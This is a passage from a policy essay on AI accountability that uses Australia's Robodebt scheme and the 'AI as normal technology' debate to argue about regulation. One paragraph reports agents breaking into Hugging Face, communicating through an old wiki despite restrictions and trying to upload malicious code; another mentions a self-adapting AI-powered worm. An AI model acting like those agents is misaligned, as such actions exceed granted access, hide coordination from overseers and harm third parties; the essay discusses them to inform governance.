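Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a readable algorithm may achieve little by itself. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used the scheme to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income, so the average was wrong for anyone whose earnings varied.

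Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost her job. For the next 13 fortnights she truthfully reported no income and received a benefit of A$500 each time. The formula assumed that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If that income would have disqualified her, the government would claim back 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, although she owed nothing. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years before.

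Officials had removed most of the human checks, and reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. A federal judge later put the unlawful claims against some 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion.

The government's own lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging would probably be unlawful without new legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled against the method in several cases. An appeal would have led to a public hearing, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The following year, an inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had left.

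Robodebt involved no machine learning, opacity or autonomy, so none of these is necessary for mass harm or for evading responsibility. The case supports Kroll's view that the people who choose a tool must answer for it. The technology still mattered, because automation let officials repeat one mistake hundreds of thousands of times with little effort. The formula was also simple enough that victims with payslips could redo the calculation and show a tribunal the error. They would have had no such calculation to redo if the officials had used a neural network.

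### The dispute over normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of AI in general. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They expect AI's main economic effects to take decades, because companies must turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work. To limit catastrophic risks, they recommend *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over drastic restrictions.

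Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since clarified, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan (2026) adds, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds unless there is a sharp break with the past, for instance because AI systems begin to improve themselves repeatedly.

The journalist Derek Thompson challenged this thesis in May 2026 in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted its economic part, since American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%. But he thought AI's dangers were abnormal, because its new abilities can surprise even its developers, and that these dangers justified extraordinary government action.

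Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restricting models relies on a single barrier, and that openly available models are only months behind the best. They would rather spend money on protecting hospitals, schools and power grids, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. They note that programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been free for years, and that defenders came to rely on them. They concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that the American government has been poor at building resilience. A country that cannot carry out their preferred policy may need another in the meantime.

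Besides the economic figures, the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's side in 2026 concerns reliability. A paper they co-wrote, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time but cannot correct its mistakes would complete a task of 20 independent steps only 36% of the time. Companies therefore have good reason to adopt agents slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* also lists two case studies from August in which agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, though findings like this become outdated quickly.

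There is also strong evidence on the other side. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads, and calls for independent incident reporting that covers agents and open models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. Kapoor and Narayanan place their own view between those of cybersecurity experts and the AI safety community.

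A critical forum post, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the normal-technology thesis is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be true, but it is not evidence against the thesis. Singh (2026) argues more usefully in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that talk of agents "going rogue" hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the Hugging Face breach possible. This fits the normal-technology view. But he also wants independent evaluators with the power to investigate and companies with a duty to respond. The proposed FRONTIER Act would make independent verification mandatory, a provision OpenAI supports.

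Comparing AI with medicines and aircraft makes the two sides look closer. Medicines and aircraft are normal technologies, yet a regulator must approve a new drug or airliner before anyone may sell it. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary if it acts before harm occurs, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses the usual democratic process. A law requiring safety checks on a developer's own experiments would meet only the first criterion, because it would restrict the party directly responsible and go through the usual democratic process. Their objections apply more strongly to restricting a model because a stranger might misuse it. Treating AI as a normal technology is therefore compatible with creating new institutions, and the 2026 incidents suggest that some are needed, at least for developers' own agents.

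### How the concerns compound

Suppose a regulator can establish the facts in 70% of cases, has a clear standard in 70%, and can identify who is responsible in 70%. If it needs all three to finish a case, and the three are independent, it could finish only 34% of its cases (0.7³). Establishing the facts in every case would raise that to only 49%. In reality, a weakness in one can cause a weakness in another.

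For example, a council might use an AI agent to rank requests for emergency housing, with instructions to put the most vulnerable people first. The council cannot write a test with correct answers, because nobody has decided whether a pregnant teenager is more vulnerable than an old man with heart disease. Without a test, the council does not discover that the agent gives low priority to people who describe their problems briefly, and a sick man who writes two lines spends the winter on the street.

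If he sues for negligence, his lawyer must show that a careful council would have foreseen the danger. The council answers that nobody had reported such a fault, and the developer says it never recommended the model for housing. If the claim fails early, no court examines the records. The next council to buy the agent then gets no warning, and it can say just as truthfully that the harm was unforeseeable.

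The same connections can also help a regulator. Once investigators had traced the 737 Max crashes to software that trusted one sensor, every manufacturer knew about the danger, so none could call a similar accident a surprise. One well-investigated case can supply a fact, a test and a standard of care for the next. But this takes time, even when most of what is needed already exists. The Robodebt scheme ran for about four years, although the law defined the correct calculation and a payslip could prove the error.
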